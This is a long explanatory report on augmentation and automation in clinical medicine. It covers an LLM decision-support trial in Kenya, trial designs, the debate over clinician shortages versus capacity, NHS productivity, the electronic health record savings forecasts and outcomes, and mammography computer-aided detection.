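# Augmentation and Automation in Clinical Medicine: What AI and Earlier Digital Health Tools Have Delivered

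## What augmentation and automation mean, and how benefit is measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of the work of caring for patients, such as reading scans, warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, writing up a consultation or suggesting a diagnosis. For decades, AI consisted of hand-written rules ("if X, then Y") and prediction models, according to *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. In the last twenty years developers have added neural networks that interpret images and, more recently, large language models, which produce text and can respond to open questions about a patient. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 1,200 clinical AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging.

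Doctors have adopted these tools quickly. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, surveyed physicians in early 2026 and found that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, though only 17% used one to help with diagnosis (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. In November 2026, more than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, a company that sells AI tools to doctors, said they used AI daily (Vaidya, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, 2026).

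In clinical medicine, augmentation means AI supports a clinician who still makes each decision. Automation means AI carries out a task or makes a decision without a clinician deciding that case. These are two ends of a range, and people disagree about which end medicine should move toward. The AMA and the American College of Physicians want AI kept in a "supportive role", while four writers in *JAMA* argued in August 2026 that AI alone is likely to do better at medicine's cognitive work than doctors with or without it, according to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*.

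### One cough, five arrangements

A 58-year-old woman has been coughing for three weeks. She is probably getting over a viral infection, but she could have pneumonia or asthma, and a few patients like her have lung cancer.

Without AI, a doctor asks a patient with a cough how it began, whether she smokes and whether she has coughed up blood. The doctor listens to her chest, decides whether she needs an X-ray, and types the note afterwards.

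Now the clinic buys an AI scribe, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. The doctor still asks, examines and decides, and reads the draft before signing it. The clinic hopes to save time. The software can still affect the patient's care. If the draft leaves out the blood and the doctor misses the omission, the next clinician to open her record will work from a wrong history.

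In another clinic the software reads the note as the doctor types and suggests a diagnosis: possible pneumonia, consider an X-ray. This is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient during care. The doctor can act on the suggestion or ignore it. It is also the plainest example of hybrid care, in which a clinician and an AI both work on the same case and the clinician can override the AI. (Angus and colleagues use "hybrid" for something else, a tool that serves both billing and care.)

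Suppose instead that the woman never meets a doctor. She answers questions from a chat program, which diagnoses a chest infection and sends a prescription to the pharmacy. The following week a doctor reads one in every twenty such cases. If hers is not one of them, no clinician has decided anything about her, so this is automation even though the clinic employs a doctor to check. Reading a sample can expose a pattern of mistakes and so protect later patients, but it does little to protect her.

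Under full automation, the program decides alone and nobody reads individual cases. The clinic might still monitor totals, such as how many patients end up in hospital within two weeks.

The same language model could run every one of these arrangements except the one with no AI, so "augmentation" and "automation" describe how a clinic divides work between people and software, not the product itself. That division can change over time. If a doctor with forty patients to see starts accepting every suggestion, a clinic that describes its system as augmentation may be running something close to automation. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

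Official categories only partly match this range. The AMA maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the billing codes for US medical services. Its guide to classifying AI, *CPT Appendix S*, which the editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software presents relevant data without computing a score or reaching a conclusion. For example, it might mark a shadow on the woman's X-ray. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation, and the guide divides it into three levels. At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the software must give someone a reasonable chance to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts managing the patient by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

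Level I is augmentation, despite the word "autonomous", because a clinician still decides each case. Level II is harder to classify because that depends on whether anyone read the alert. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has already accepted 43 codes classified this way, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing, compared with one AI-classified code in 2021.

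### From an accurate tool to better care

To do any good, a tool must produce correct output that leads someone to act differently, and patients must do better as a result. The health system must also be able to treat more people, spend less, or at least afford the improvement. Researchers measure these separately: accuracy on test cases, process measures (what clinicians do, such as following a guideline), patient outcomes (death, a stroke, a missed cancer, a treatment that fails), and the volume and cost of care.

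Much of the evidence covers only accuracy. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health. Of these, 83% were experiments with prompts that had no human participants, and only three were controlled trials. In an April 2026 *Nature Medicine* article, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued more generally that researchers mostly test algorithms on past or tightly controlled data, and that good results there do not guarantee that clinicians will use a tool or that it will work.

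A diagnostic tool's flags can be right less often in the clinic than in testing, because a smaller share of the patients there may have the disease. Suppose software catches 90% of lung cancers and correctly clears 90% of people without one. If developers test it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have cancer, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so nine flags in ten are right. If doctors then use the same software on 1,000 people with a cough, ten of whom have cancer, it flags nine correctly and 99 wrongly, so only one flag in twelve is right. A doctor who gets eleven false alarms for every real one may well stop checking them.

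*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, see most patients. Some officers used an electronic record with a built-in language model that displayed comments on their notes as they wrote and raised a red alert when it classified an entry as wrong or harmful. Others used the same record without the model. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

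Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs from red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest. The experts thought the officers' response was clinically unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

The care that officers recorded still improved. Reviewers who read 2,000 consultation records found that officers with the AI had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, where a figure below 1 favours the AI. The 95% confidence interval (roughly,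 the range of effects that fit the data) was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result leans towards a benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

Several things could explain why better notes did not clearly improve health, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues point to factors outside the clinic that affect recovery, and they designed the trial to detect a larger effect than the one they saw. The reviewers also judged care from the notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the writing more than the treatment. Consistent with this, the researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups in correct antibiotic use or incorrect antimalarial prescribing.

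Volume did not change either, with the median consultation taking 11 minutes in both groups. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with the AI, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

If the consultations had become shorter, someone would still have had to decide how to use the time saved. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Joshua Hatherley (2019) doubted that patients would get that time. They argued that hospitals can count patients treated far more easily than they can measure care, and so may use any time saved to treat more people. That may be what a crowded system needs, provided that clinicians' time was what limited the number of patients it could treat.

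A tool can be useful without improving patients' outcomes. An AI scribe is worth having if patients do no worse and their doctors see more of them or get home earlier. An automated service for coughs could be worth having if it matched ordinary care at a lower price. But researchers have to show that patients do no worse, which takes a different kind of trial from one that looks for an improvement.

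### How studies test for benefit

An individually randomised trial assigns each patient by chance to care with or without the tool. With enough patients, the two groups are otherwise alike, so a difference in results comes from the tool. Trials of clinical advice are prone to contamination, because a doctor who learns something from the AI's comments on one patient's cough can use it to treat the next patient, even one in the group without AI.

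Agweyu and colleagues avoided this by running a cluster-randomised trial, in which whole clinics, hospitals or clinicians are assigned to use a tool or not. They assigned clinical officers instead of patients. Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. If each cluster has *m* patients and ρ measures how alike they are, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The Kenyan trial had 103 officers with about 91 patients each, so even a ρ of 0.01 would reduce its 9,347 patients to an effective sample of about 4,900.

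Having few clusters also makes unbalanced groups more likely. One Kenyan clinic, Pipeline, contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group. Imbalances like that help explain how the raw failure rate could be slightly higher with the AI while the adjusted odds ratio favoured it, and they make the result depend on the statistical model. Assigning clinicians also does not keep the groups completely separate. For a time, a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the AI.

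A health system that has already decided to introduce a tool everywhere may prefer a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site starts without the tool and the sites switch over in random order until all of them have it. Each site serves as its own comparison. But because AI use is concentrated in the later months, changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the tool. If the rollout runs from winter into summer, for example, coughs will clear up faster as the tool spreads, even if the tool does nothing. Researchers have to estimate and remove that trend, and they may estimate it badly.

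Non-inferiority trials suit the scribe and the automated cough service because they test whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. Researchers can use any of the randomised designs for such a trial. If treatment fails for 2% of patients under ordinary care and the margin is half a percentage point, they can declare the new method non-inferior only if the data rule out a failure rate more than half a point higher. Researchers have to judge how large the margin should be, and a wide one lets a worse method pass. Careless conduct also favours the new method, because the two groups look more alike when clinicians ignore the tool.

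An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference has not shown non-inferiority, though readers often assume it has. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI safe in their abstract, but caution that their trial had no non-inferiority framework and does not establish equal safety. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction in serious harm or a near doubling. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

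The cheapest study design involves no random assignment. Researchers compare how outcomes changed among clinicians who adopted a tool and among those who did not. If adopters went from 20 patients a day to 22 while the others went from 20 to 21, the estimated effect is one patient a day. Subtracting the change among non-adopters removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a bad flu season. Health systems' routine records can supply data on very large numbers of patients. But the estimate is valid only if adopters would otherwise have changed as the non-adopters did. Doctors who volunteer for new software may already be reorganising their clinics, in which case the estimate would include the effect of the reorganisation.

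## Is the shortage one of workers or of capacity?

People who argue for more AI in medicine often begin with a forecast that there will not be enough clinicians. In one widely quoted forecast, the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, projects that the United States will be short of between 13,500 and 86,000 doctors by 2036 (*The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand*, 2024). The federal Health Resources and Services Administration expects a larger gap of 141,160 doctors in 2038 (*State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025*, 2025), including 70,610 in primary care (*State of the Primary Care Workforce, 2025*, 2025). Worldwide, the World Health Organization expects a shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, against a present workforce of just over 70 million (*Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*).

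All of these figures depend on what the forecasters count as demand. In broad terms, the AAMC's modellers estimated how many doctors a larger and older population would need to keep receiving the level of care that Americans received in 2021. They added about 37,100 doctors for shortages that already existed. They separately calculated that if underserved communities had faced fewer barriers to care, the country would already have been short of 117,100 to 202,800 doctors in 2021.

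The forecasts change considerably between editions. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) put the gap at 187,130 doctors in 2037, and about a year later the agency's estimate was a quarter lower. The AAMC's upper figure fell from 124,000 in its 2021 report to 86,000 in its 2024 report because the later one allowed for growth in hospital training posts. The AAMC has since built a new model with the research organisation RAND. Michael Dill, the AAMC's director of workforce studies, said in his *Annual Address on the State of the Physician Workforce* (2025) that shortages could reach 155,000 doctors in primary care and 174,000 in specialty care by 2050.

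Forecasts have also swung from surplus to shortage. Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026) recount in *Physician Competition* that in 1981 a committee set up at Congress's request predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000. Congress responded by ending its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates stayed roughly constant until the mid-2000s. By 2005 the committee's successor was predicting a shortage of 85,000 by 2020. A shortage may well be coming now, but its size is too uncertain to determine which remedy to fund.

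Another explanation is that health systems lack usable capacity, meaning the amount of care they can deliver in a given period with the staff, time, rooms, equipment and rules they have. A hospital can employ enough surgeons and still keep patients waiting because it has no free beds. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, argued in *NHS productivity puzzle* (2023) that staff in the English health service waste effort working around missing beds and equipment, and that extra staff could reduce the backlog only if the system also had more beds and equipment.

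Many others who make the capacity argument sell tools, so they have an interest in presenting software that saves clinicians' hours as a remedy. The AAMC has an interest too. Its *Addressing the Physician Workforce Shortage* quotes only the upper figure of 86,000 and endorses a bill to fund 14,000 more training posts.

### More than 24 hours of work a day

The capacity argument is easiest to check in primary care, because researchers have estimated how long the work takes. One US team used a national health survey to simulate 1,000 panels, or doctors' patient lists, of 2,500 adults each. They estimated that a doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give one panel everything that guidelines recommended in 2020. Preventive care took 14.1 hours, ten common chronic diseases 7.2, acute problems 2.2, and notes and electronic messages 3.2. Counselling took more than ten of the preventive hours, including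 4.1 for obesity.

The researchers then modelled a doctor working with a team. They moved preventive tasks to dietitians, counsellors and other staff wherever professional rules allowed it, and assumed that colleagues could take on half of the chronic and acute work and a fifth of the notes and messages. The doctor's day fell to 9.3 hours. Both fractions are guesses, since the researchers found little data on how much time teams save on those tasks.

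Doctors work long hours. I.M. Matters' *PCPs average over 60 hours a week caring for patients* (2025) reports a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of 406 primary care doctors at Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. The researchers added the doctors' appointment time in 2021 to the time they spent in the electronic record outside scheduled visits. A full-time doctor worked a median of 61.8 hours a week over a 46-week year and had 1,668 patients, or 1.7 hours per patient per year.

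The simulated doctor has 50% more patients than the real one and spends more time on each, and these two differences contribute roughly equally to the gap in their hours. Assuming about 250 working days a year, 26.7 hours a day is 2.7 hours per patient per year, an hour more than the Boston doctors provided.

The *Annals* researchers think the discrepancy probably reflects needs that go unmet because of how the United States pays for and organises primary care. Alternatively, the guidelines may recommend too much care, since a sound recommendation can still be a poor use of a doctor's limited time. The simulation also counts ten minutes separately for each disease, though a doctor can discuss diabetes and blood pressure together. Allowing for this overlap reduced the estimated time by only 1.2 hours a day.

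Doctors who see fewer patients do not free up a proportional amount of time. Gabe Weinreb and colleagues, in *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns*, compared doctors who had cut their monthly visits by at least 10% with 16,477 who had not. After a year, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% relative to the others, but their time in the electronic record had fallen by only 21.2%. Record-keeping outside scheduled hours rose by nearly 40% per visit, according to UCSF DoC-IT's *When Primary Care Physicians See Fewer Patients, Their Workload Doesn't Shrink*. These doctors' patients became more complex, which explains some of the difference. Patients also send messages and need test results followed up in months when they have no appointment.

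The worker account and the capacity account concern different parts of the same calculation. The number of doctors a population needs equals the number of patients times the hours each patient takes in a year, divided by the hours each doctor works. At the Boston rates, a million patients need about 600 full-time doctors. Medical schools can supply the 600, but if clinics cut the time per patient by a tenth without harming anyone, the same patients need only 540.

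### More staff than extra patients in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) is a useful test because it has hired clinicians quickly since 2019 but added few beds. *Future challenges for health and social care provision in the UK* (2025), by Max Warner and Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, compares the growth in staff with the growth in treatment. The journalist John Rentoul reproduces its figures in *Wes Streeting has won the spending review* (2025). The NHS had 18% more consultants (senior specialists), 32% more resident doctors (doctors in training) and 23% more nurses and health visitors than in 2019. Outpatient appointments had risen by 12%, admissions through accident and emergency departments by 2%, and other hospital admissions by 9%.

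The Institute for Government found a similar mismatch in *Performance Tracker 2025* (2025). Between January 2020 and January 2025, hospital staff numbers rose by 21.7%, while completed cases of planned treatment rose by 7.0%. All 42 NHS areas in England had more staff, but completed cases fell in 14 of them.

Diagnostic tests were an exception, rising by 19.1%, nearly as fast as staff. The Institute suggests this could be because the previous government had paid for community diagnostic centres, which added rooms and scanners as well as people. This is suggestive evidence that the shortage is one of capacity, though the money was not assigned at random.

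Hospital beds are also in short supply. The NHS had 4.2% more general and acute beds in 2024–25 than in 2019–20, but on average 93.4% of them were full. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine recommends a ceiling of 85% to leave room for surges. On a typical day, 12,663 patients were still in hospital although they met the criteria for discharge. They took up the equivalent of 12% of general and acute beds, which hiring more surgeons would do little to free.

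Beds are unlikely to explain all of the lost productivity. The Institute also blames a shortage of managers and the growing share of inexperienced staff. Resident doctors' strikes forced the NHS to cancel more than 1.3 million appointments and procedures, and sickness absence was higher in 2024–25 than in any year before the pandemic. Warner and Zaranko leave open whether the loss is temporary or the pandemic did lasting damage through sicker patients and changed working habits.

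Recent figures partly support the more hopeful view. The IFS found 3.6% more consultants and 6.4% more nurses and health visitors in January to July 2024 than in the same months of 2023, but 10.3% more planned admissions and 9.2% more outpatient appointments (Healthcare Management's *NHS hospital productivity starting to rebound, IFS finds*). Beds had grown by 4.2% in five years, so a lack of beds evidently did not prevent a 10% rise in planned admissions. A person interviewed by the Institute for Government credited extra spending on weekend clinics and overtime, which use the same rooms for longer. Productivity in late 2024 was still about 8% below its 2019–20 level.

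More activity did not shorten the waiting list much: it fell from 7.5 million cases to 7.4 million. In 2024–25 outpatient appointments grew by 9.4% but completed waits by only 4.0%, according to Healthcare Management's *Higher hospital productivity not resulting in large fall in wait times*, so there were about 5% more appointments for each completed wait.

*Why isn't hospital productivity growth bringing down the waiting list more quickly* (IFS, 2025) attributes the slow progress to patients receiving more appointments and procedures before they leave the list. New referrals had grown by only 1.9%, and hospitals had not diverted the extra effort to emergencies. In orthopaedics, hospitals did about 9% more work to discharge 3% more patients, while in general surgery they did over 5% more work and discharged fewer. If each patient had needed only as much activity as in the year before, the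 list would have been more than a million cases shorter.

The IFS could not establish why this happened. Patients may have been sicker, though a measure that gives extra weight to complex procedures grew little faster than simple counts, or they may have received better care. Hospitals also had a financial reason to do more per patient, because the government tied some of their funding to the volume of activity instead of to completed waits. Counting appointments could also overstate how much capacity an AI tool has added, because appointments can increase without more patients completing their waits.

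### How much a faster step can add

The English figures are easier to understand with a simple model. Suppose every patient on a hospital's list needs a consultation, then a scan, then an operation. The hospital can do 20 consultations, 12 scans and 10 operations a day. Since nobody finishes without an operation, it can treat at most 10 patients a day:

patients per day = smallest of (20, 12, 10) = 10

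The operating theatre is the bottleneck, the step that limits how many patients the hospital can treat. If AI doubles the number of consultations to 40 a day, the hospital still treats 10 patients a day, and the queue for a scan grows by 28 patients a day instead of 8. If the hospital opens a second theatre and can do 20 operations a day, it treats only two more patients a day, because the scanner can handle only 12 and becomes the new bottleneck.

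Most patients do not need every step, which can change the answer. If 50% need a scan and 40% need an operation, 12 scans a day are enough for 24 patients and 10 operations are enough for 25. Consultations are then the bottleneck, so a tool that speeds them up lets the hospital treat more patients. A hospital therefore needs to know its mix of patients to tell whether a faster clinic will help.

The model does not account for the staff that steps often share. A surgeon who finishes clinic early, for example, may be able to operate for longer if a theatre, an anaesthetist and a bed are free. The model also does not account for uneven patient arrivals. A step that is nearly full on average will turn people away on busy days, so a ward at 93% occupancy can delay care elsewhere in the hospital even though it has spare beds on average.

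Where clinicians' time is the bottleneck, a second formula limits what a time-saving tool can add. Let *f* be the share of working time that a task takes and *s* the share of that task that AI removes. Each patient then takes 1 − *fs* of the time they took before, so the number of patients a clinician can see rises by a factor of at most

1/(1 − *fs*)

If a doctor sees 20 patients in eight hours, each patient takes 24 minutes. If a fifth of that time goes to notes, an AI scribe that halves the time spent on notes saves 2.4 minutes per patient, and the doctor can see 22.2 patients in the same eight hours, or 11% more. Even a scribe that eliminated the time spent on notes would raise the number to only 25. Engineers use the same reasoning, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a computer speeds up when only one part of it gets faster.

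The 11% is an upper limit. The time the doctor spends checking the draft has to be subtracted from the saving *s*. Twenty savings of 2.4 minutes add up to 48 minutes, but if they are scattered through the day, they may only make appointments less rushed. The clinic also has to book the extra patients. If the doctor works in the hospital with 10 operations a day and every patient needs one, the number of completed treatments does not rise.

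The formula shows why software that does paperwork helps most when colleagues have already taken over the other work a doctor can delegate. In the primary care simulation, notes and messages take a doctor working alone 3.2 hours out of 26.7, and halving that time would raise capacity by about 6%. They take a doctor with a team 2.6 hours out of 9.3, and halving that time would raise capacity by 16%.

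Team care also saves far more time, removing 17.4 of the 26.7 hours. This lets a doctor look after nearly three times as many patients to the same standard without AI. Other people have to do that work, so team care replaces part of the shortage of doctors with a need for dietitians, counsellors and nurses. They are cheaper and take less time to train, but American payment rules make it harder to use them. When the researchers published their simulation, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid for a dietitian's advice only if the patient had diabetes, kidney disease or a kidney transplant.

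### Places without enough clinicians

The capacity account fails in places that have too few clinicians to begin with. Advisory Board's *Which specialties will be hit hardest by the physician shortage* (2026) reports that HRSA expects the supply of doctors in 2038 to meet 95% of demand in American metropolitan areas and 42% elsewhere. If every doctor gained the full 11%, supply would rise to more than 100% of demand in metropolitan areas, eliminating the projected shortage there, but only to 47% in the rest of the country.

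In 2023, 7.2% of US counties had no primary care doctor, so tools that help a local doctor are of no use there. Those counties need a clinician to move in, a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe), remote consultations, or an automated service. The case for automation is therefore strongest where augmentation can do least. That does not make automation safe, and its errors may do more harm to patients who live far from a hospital.

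Rules that limit training cause part of the shortage of workers. Gottlieb and Nicholson point out that between 1980 and 2025 the US population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. Medicare helps pay for residency, the hospital training that new doctors must complete, but in 1998 it capped the number of posts it would support at each hospital's 1996 level. Committees made up mostly of doctors decide whether a hospital may add training posts in their own specialty. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

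Scope-of-practice laws, which set out what each profession may do, also determine how far other staff can fill the gap. Since 1984, 27 states have passed laws that let nurse practitioners diagnose, treat and prescribe independently. The rest require supervision. Gottlieb and Nicholson think nurse practitioners are part of the reason the predicted shortage has been hard to see in family medicine. The average wait for a family medicine appointment was 20.3 days in 2009 and 20.6 in 2022. By 2025 it had risen to 23.5 days, compared with an average of 31 across the specialties surveyed.

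The 2025 survey covered only 15 large cities, where one would expect a shortage to show least. Gottlieb and Nicholson also estimate that when nurse practitioners become 1% cheaper relative to doctors, employers raise the ratio of nurse practitioners to doctors by about 2%. They infer this by comparing areas with more and fewer college graduates, so the estimate holds only if demand for nurse practitioners does not differ between those areas for other reasons.

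HRSA projects a shortage of 70,610 primary care doctors in 2038, but also a surplus of 72,910 nurse practitioners and 6,660 physician assistants, who can also treat patients after shorter training than a doctor's. The surplus is larger than the shortage, but the professions are only partly interchangeable, and HRSA says only that the surplus may ease the shortage to some degree. Dill's AAMC projections show smaller shortages by 2050 if states widen what nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do and doctors hand more work to them.

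Legislators could therefore add a good deal of capacity by changing the rules. Doctors defend many of these rules as protection for patients, who often cannot judge the quality of care themselves. That is a serious argument, but it concerns quality, so anyone who accepts it should ask for evidence of how patients fare with new kinds of clinician as well as with new software.

### What happens to the time saved

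If a tool does free some capacity, patients may use it up at once. The Boston doctors could use an 11% gain in time to expand their panels from 1,668 patients to about 1,850, or to give each current patient 1.9 hours a year instead of 1.7. The second choice would not shorten any queue, but it might be better if the missing hour of recommended care is worth having. A study that counted only visits or new patients would show no gain from it.

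Virtual wards in England show how hard it can be to measure the effect of extra capacity. In a virtual ward, hospital staff look after patients in their own homes, which should free physical beds. The number of virtual beds grew from 10,421 in September 2023 to 12,497 a year later, but the Institute for Government found no drop in the occupancy of physical beds. The institute suggests that hospitals may have filled the freed beds straight away with patients from the backlog. If so, the policy worked, because people who would have gone untreated got beds.

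But virtual wards also need staff, and hospitals may take them from other work. Evaluations of the wards have had mixed results. NHS England found that in the South East every two and a half admissions to a virtual ward were associated with one fewer unplanned hospital admission. Researchers at a medium-sized hospital found that a day in a virtual ward cost £935, compared with £536 for a day in a hospital bed, and that virtual ward patients were more likely to return to hospital.

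## What earlier digital health tools promised and what they did

Virtual wards, like many older digital tools, did not clearly deliver what their supporters expected. Some tools never reached most of the doctors and patients they were meant for, while others reached almost everyone but did not bring the promised gains. The difference matters to funders because subsidies and training can help a good tool spread but only add to the cost of one that does little.

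### Electronic records and the $81 billion forecast

An electronic health record is a digital version of a patient's chart. Most systems also let doctors order drugs and tests on screen and warn them about dangerous drug combinations. Few American hospitals had one in 2005, when RAND researchers forecast that the records could eventually save the country more than $81 billion a year, nearly 5% of US health spending at the time.

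Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, expected about $77 billion of the savings to come from efficiency, including $34.7 billion from shorter hospital stays and $13.7 billion from less paperwork for nurses. Most of the other savings would come from preventing harmful drug errors. They thought better prevention and management of chronic disease could double the total, and the Commonwealth Fund (2005) reported the doubled figure, $162 billion a year.

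The researchers started from published studies of individual hospitals and clinics, though there were few good ones. They scaled the results up to a country in which 90% of providers had electronic records, the records could exchange data, and staff had reorganised their work around them. When a study found no benefit, or a loss, the researchers assumed that the hospital had probably installed its system badly or had not finished installing it.

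That assumption makes the forecast hard to test, because a hospital that saves nothing can be counted as one that failed to use its records properly. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that they were estimating what could happen, not predicting what would. Companies that sold hospital software and equipment, including Cerner and GE Healthcare, paid for the study, according to Health Imaging.

In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to install electronic records and make "meaningful use" of them. The Congressional Budget Office was far less hopeful than RAND. It expected Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to spend $32.7 billion under the act by 2019 and save about $12.5 billion (Congressional Research Service, *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*). The subsidies eventually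 passed $35 billion (Healthcare IT News, *10 years on from meaningful use, major progress despite the challenges*, 2019).

The HITECH subsidies did increase hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* describes a comparison of 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the subsidies with 851 that were not. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. The researchers concluded that hospitals would not have adopted the records on that scale without the subsidies.

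Two other RAND researchers, Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones, revisited the forecast in 2013. Annual health spending had risen by $800 billion since 2005, and they judged that quality and efficiency were "only marginally better (if that)" (Kellermann and Jones, 2013). They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers who had not changed how they worked, according to RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013).

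The rise in spending does not refute the forecast, because nobody knows what Americans would have spent without the records, and the conditions that Hillestad and colleagues had set were still unmet. But a government deciding whether to spend $35 billion needs to know how hospitals will probably use a tool, and the $81 billion figure was only an estimate of what ideal use might save.

### What the records did for patients and costs

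Economists have since tested electronic records more directly by comparing changes at hospitals that installed them with changes at hospitals that had not yet done so. In *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen (2021) reviewed 975 papers and summarised 65 in detail. They concluded that electronic records and related systems improve care and lower costs, but that the gains so far are modest, take years to appear and vary widely between providers.

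Studies in medical journals report more favorable results than those in economics journals. In the most recent medical review that Bronsoler and colleagues cite, 30 of 37 studies found a benefit and none found harm. Most such studies compare places that have a system with places that do not, so the software can look more effective than it is if well-run hospitals buy it earlier.

One of the more careful economic studies, by Leila Agha, used Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005. Four years after hospitals adopted the new systems, spending on their patients had risen 4%, while deaths and readmissions had not changed. RAND had forecast that spending would fall by about the same amount.

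Some of that extra spending may reflect billing practices, because electronic records make documentation easier, which can help hospitals charge for work that used to go unpaid or make patients look sicker than they are. Another study of computerised ordering systems in four states found that patients' recorded severity rose after installation, but only in hospitals outside a Medicare programme that audits inflated bills. This suggests exaggeration, although a different study found no significant effect on severity or spending.

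Later studies are more encouraging. A study of Medicare claims from 2008 to 2013 found that hospitals that added features to their electronic records had fewer deaths, though only after several years. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied births in American hospitals between 1995 and 2006 and estimated that a 10% increase in adoption of electronic records cut newborn deaths by 3%. They checked the result using changes in state privacy laws, which altered how attractive the systems were to hospitals for reasons unrelated to their quality of care. The benefits also seem to be larger for sicker patients, whose care involves more people and more information.

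Costs followed a similar course in a study by David Dranove and colleagues, jumping when hospitals installed electronic records and then beginning to decline. In New York nursing homes, productivity rose by about 1% after installation, and by at least 1.5% more in homes that encouraged staff to solve problems together.

New York State had invested more than $840 million in health information systems since 2007, and by 2014–15 the average hospital had 5.48 of six basic electronic functions. A study of more than 180 of the state's hospitals found no link between use of the systems and mortality, patient satisfaction or emergency waiting times. Hospitals that used their records more had higher readmission and complication rates, perhaps because some of them served poorer areas. The study covers only two years, and almost every hospital had almost every function, which left little variation from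 which to detect an effect. It is therefore only weak evidence that the records have no effect, though it provides no better evidence of the large gains the state sought.

The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* reaches a similar conclusion for the country as a whole, finding that individual studies show value but none has shown a favourable effect across the industry. The evidence suggests that electronic records were a worthwhile investment for some patients, that the benefits came slowly, and that the forecast savings have not appeared.

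### Software that marked mammograms

Computer-aided detection was an early form of augmentation in imaging. The software marked suspicious areas on a mammogram. After reading the image once, the radiologist looked again at the marked areas before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The software's makers hoped it would catch cancers that a tired or hurried radiologist had missed.

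Early evidence for computer-aided detection in mammography looked good. In a study of 12,860 screening mammograms that Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published in 2001, radiologists found 41 cancers by themselves and eight more after looking at the software's marks. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the first product in 1998, and Medicare soon paid extra for its use. By 2008 American radiologists were using the software on about three-quarters of screening mammograms, up from under 5% in 2001.

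In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported how computer-aided detection software performed in ordinary practice. They used about 429,000 mammograms from 43 screening centres in three states, seven of which had adopted the software. After adoption, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 such women. Biopsies rose by nearly 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. The software was new to these centres, so their radiologists may still have been learning to ignore its false marks.

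A larger study that Constance Lehman and colleagues published in 2015 makes that explanation less likely. In it, 271 radiologists read more than 625,000 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. They detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Radiologists who had read mammograms both ways missed more cancers with the software. Lehman and colleagues put the software's cost at more than $400 million a year.

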